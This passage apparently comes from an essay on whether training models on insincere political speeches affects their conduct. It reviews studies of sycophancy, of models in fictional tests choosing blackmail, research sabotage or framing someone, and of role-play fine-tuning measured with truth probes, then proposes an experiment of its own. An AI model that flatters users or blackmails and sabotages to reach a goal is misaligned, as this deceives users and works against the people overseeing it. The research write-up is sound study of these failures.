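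Later training can also shape a model's answers. Developers train chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, which would push them towards socially acceptable survey responses. Users who sincerely enjoy agreement can teach a model to flatter through their thumbs-up ratings, and strategic raters could distort the model on purpose. Wang and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made sycophancy covert, but they had no pretrained models for comparison, so they can't say at which stage models began to avoid overt sycophancy.

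### When stated principles change conduct

A model that learns to state a principle won't necessarily act on it. Anthropic tested what makes a model do so in experiments on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The experiments put models into fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22 per cent of cases.

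The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both sets of examples showed the right behaviour, so the explanations seem to account for most of the further drop.

A third set of examples worked at least as well as the first, with about a tenth of the text. In these, the user faced the temptation and the assistant only gave advice. The quality of that advice mattered. As a last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. The trained model misbehaved in about 1 per cent of cases when the researchers included this step and in 19 per cent when they skipped it.

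Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the models didn't apply everything they learned about Claude to themselves. They gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

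Documents taught the models the content of the constitution better than chats with the same information did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a chat can teach a model both that the information is true and that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about it. They haven't confirmed this explanation. The candidate's speeches are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can learn from them either what she said or what sort of speaker says it.

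The principles in these experiments were the developer's own, and Claude wrote the training texts to agree with them. Campaign speeches are less consistent, and the reasons in them may have had little to do with why the speaker took her position, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. But if training on reasons carries over to a model's conduct better than training on bare examples does, a model trained on the candidate's public arguments for the rent cap might act on them more faithfully than she does. That could be an advantage for people who value the impartial reasons politicians give in public, but a system meant to serve her private preference would serve it less well.

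### Playing a part without believing it

Fine-tuning can also change what a model says while changing little else. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

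The researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. They set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also made the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In another test, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the belief.

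After training on 300 answers in each character's voice, a large Llama model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. Yet the character's false beliefs moved up the truth scale by only 0.05. The model defended those beliefs in 14 per cent of challenges and reasoned from them about a third of the time.

Deeper character training had a stronger effect. This method trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short written description of the character's voice and outlook, then adds passages in which the character reflects on itself. After this training, the model defended the beliefs 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. The beliefs moved up the truth scale by 0.12, more than twice as far as after the simpler training.

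By analogy, a model fine-tuned on a modest number of the candidate's speeches might say 8 fluently and drop it as soon as a user objected. But support for a rent cap isn't true or false in the way a belief about the aether is, and a truth probe may not detect a preference at all. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might partly track how plausible or familiar a statement is. A user's objection is also a mild form of social pressure. A model that gives way may never have adopted the belief, or it may have adopted it and then deferred to the user, which would suggest that it fits its answers to the listener.

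### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained matched models on sincere and insincere statements by the same people, so they leave open how much the insincerity itself matters. A direct test would need speakers whose private views the researchers knew, and who addressed more than one audience. It could work like this:

1. Several hundred people vote in secret on 40 policies, knowing that the result will decide how the researchers spend a sum of money.
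2. Each person writes two short speeches about every policy, one for an audience that supports it and one for an audience that opposes it.
3. For half the policies, chosen at random, speakers earn a bonus when readers correctly guess their secret vote. For the other half, they earn it when the audience likes the speech.
4. The researchers train one copy of a model on the speeches that rewarded candour and another on the speeches that rewarded popularity, naming the speaker and the audience each time.
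5. They ask both copies, and the untrained original, about new policies. The person asking sometimes supports the policy, sometimes opposes it and sometimes gives no hint. The models also divide a budget between the policies.

The main measure would be how far a model's rating shifts between a supporter and an opponent. Suppose the original model shifts by 1 point because it already flatters users a little, the copy trained on candid speeches shifts by 1.1 points, and the copy trained on crowd-pleasing speeches shifts by 2.4. The 1.3-point difference between the two copies would be the effect of insincerity, because the authors, audiences and amount of training were the same for both. The budget would show whether insincerity affects the model's choices as well as its words.

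Researchers could train another copy of the model on the crowd-pleasing speeches with each speaker's secret vote attached. If it shifted less than the copy trained without the votes, developers might be able to keep insincere statements in the training data as long as they labelled them. The finding that explanations improve training gives some reason to expect a smaller shift, but none of these studies tested it.

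An easier version could reuse the speeches that Chalkidis and Brandl collected. The European Parliament publishes how each member voted in roll-call votes, so researchers could train one model on speeches that matched the speaker's vote and another on speeches that contradicted it. This would test whether a model learns the gap between what members say and how they vote. It would be weaker evidence about sincerity, because parties watch how their members vote, and a member who argues for a bill and then votes against it may have meant the speech.

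Either version could understate the effect of insincere data on commercial models. Every copy would start from a model that had already been trained on a vast amount of political speech, and a small amount of extra training may change what it says without changing the underlying model much, as happened with the historical characters. A full test would have to vary the sincerity of the text from the start of pretraining. That would cost far more, and nobody knows what the writers of most of that text privately thought.
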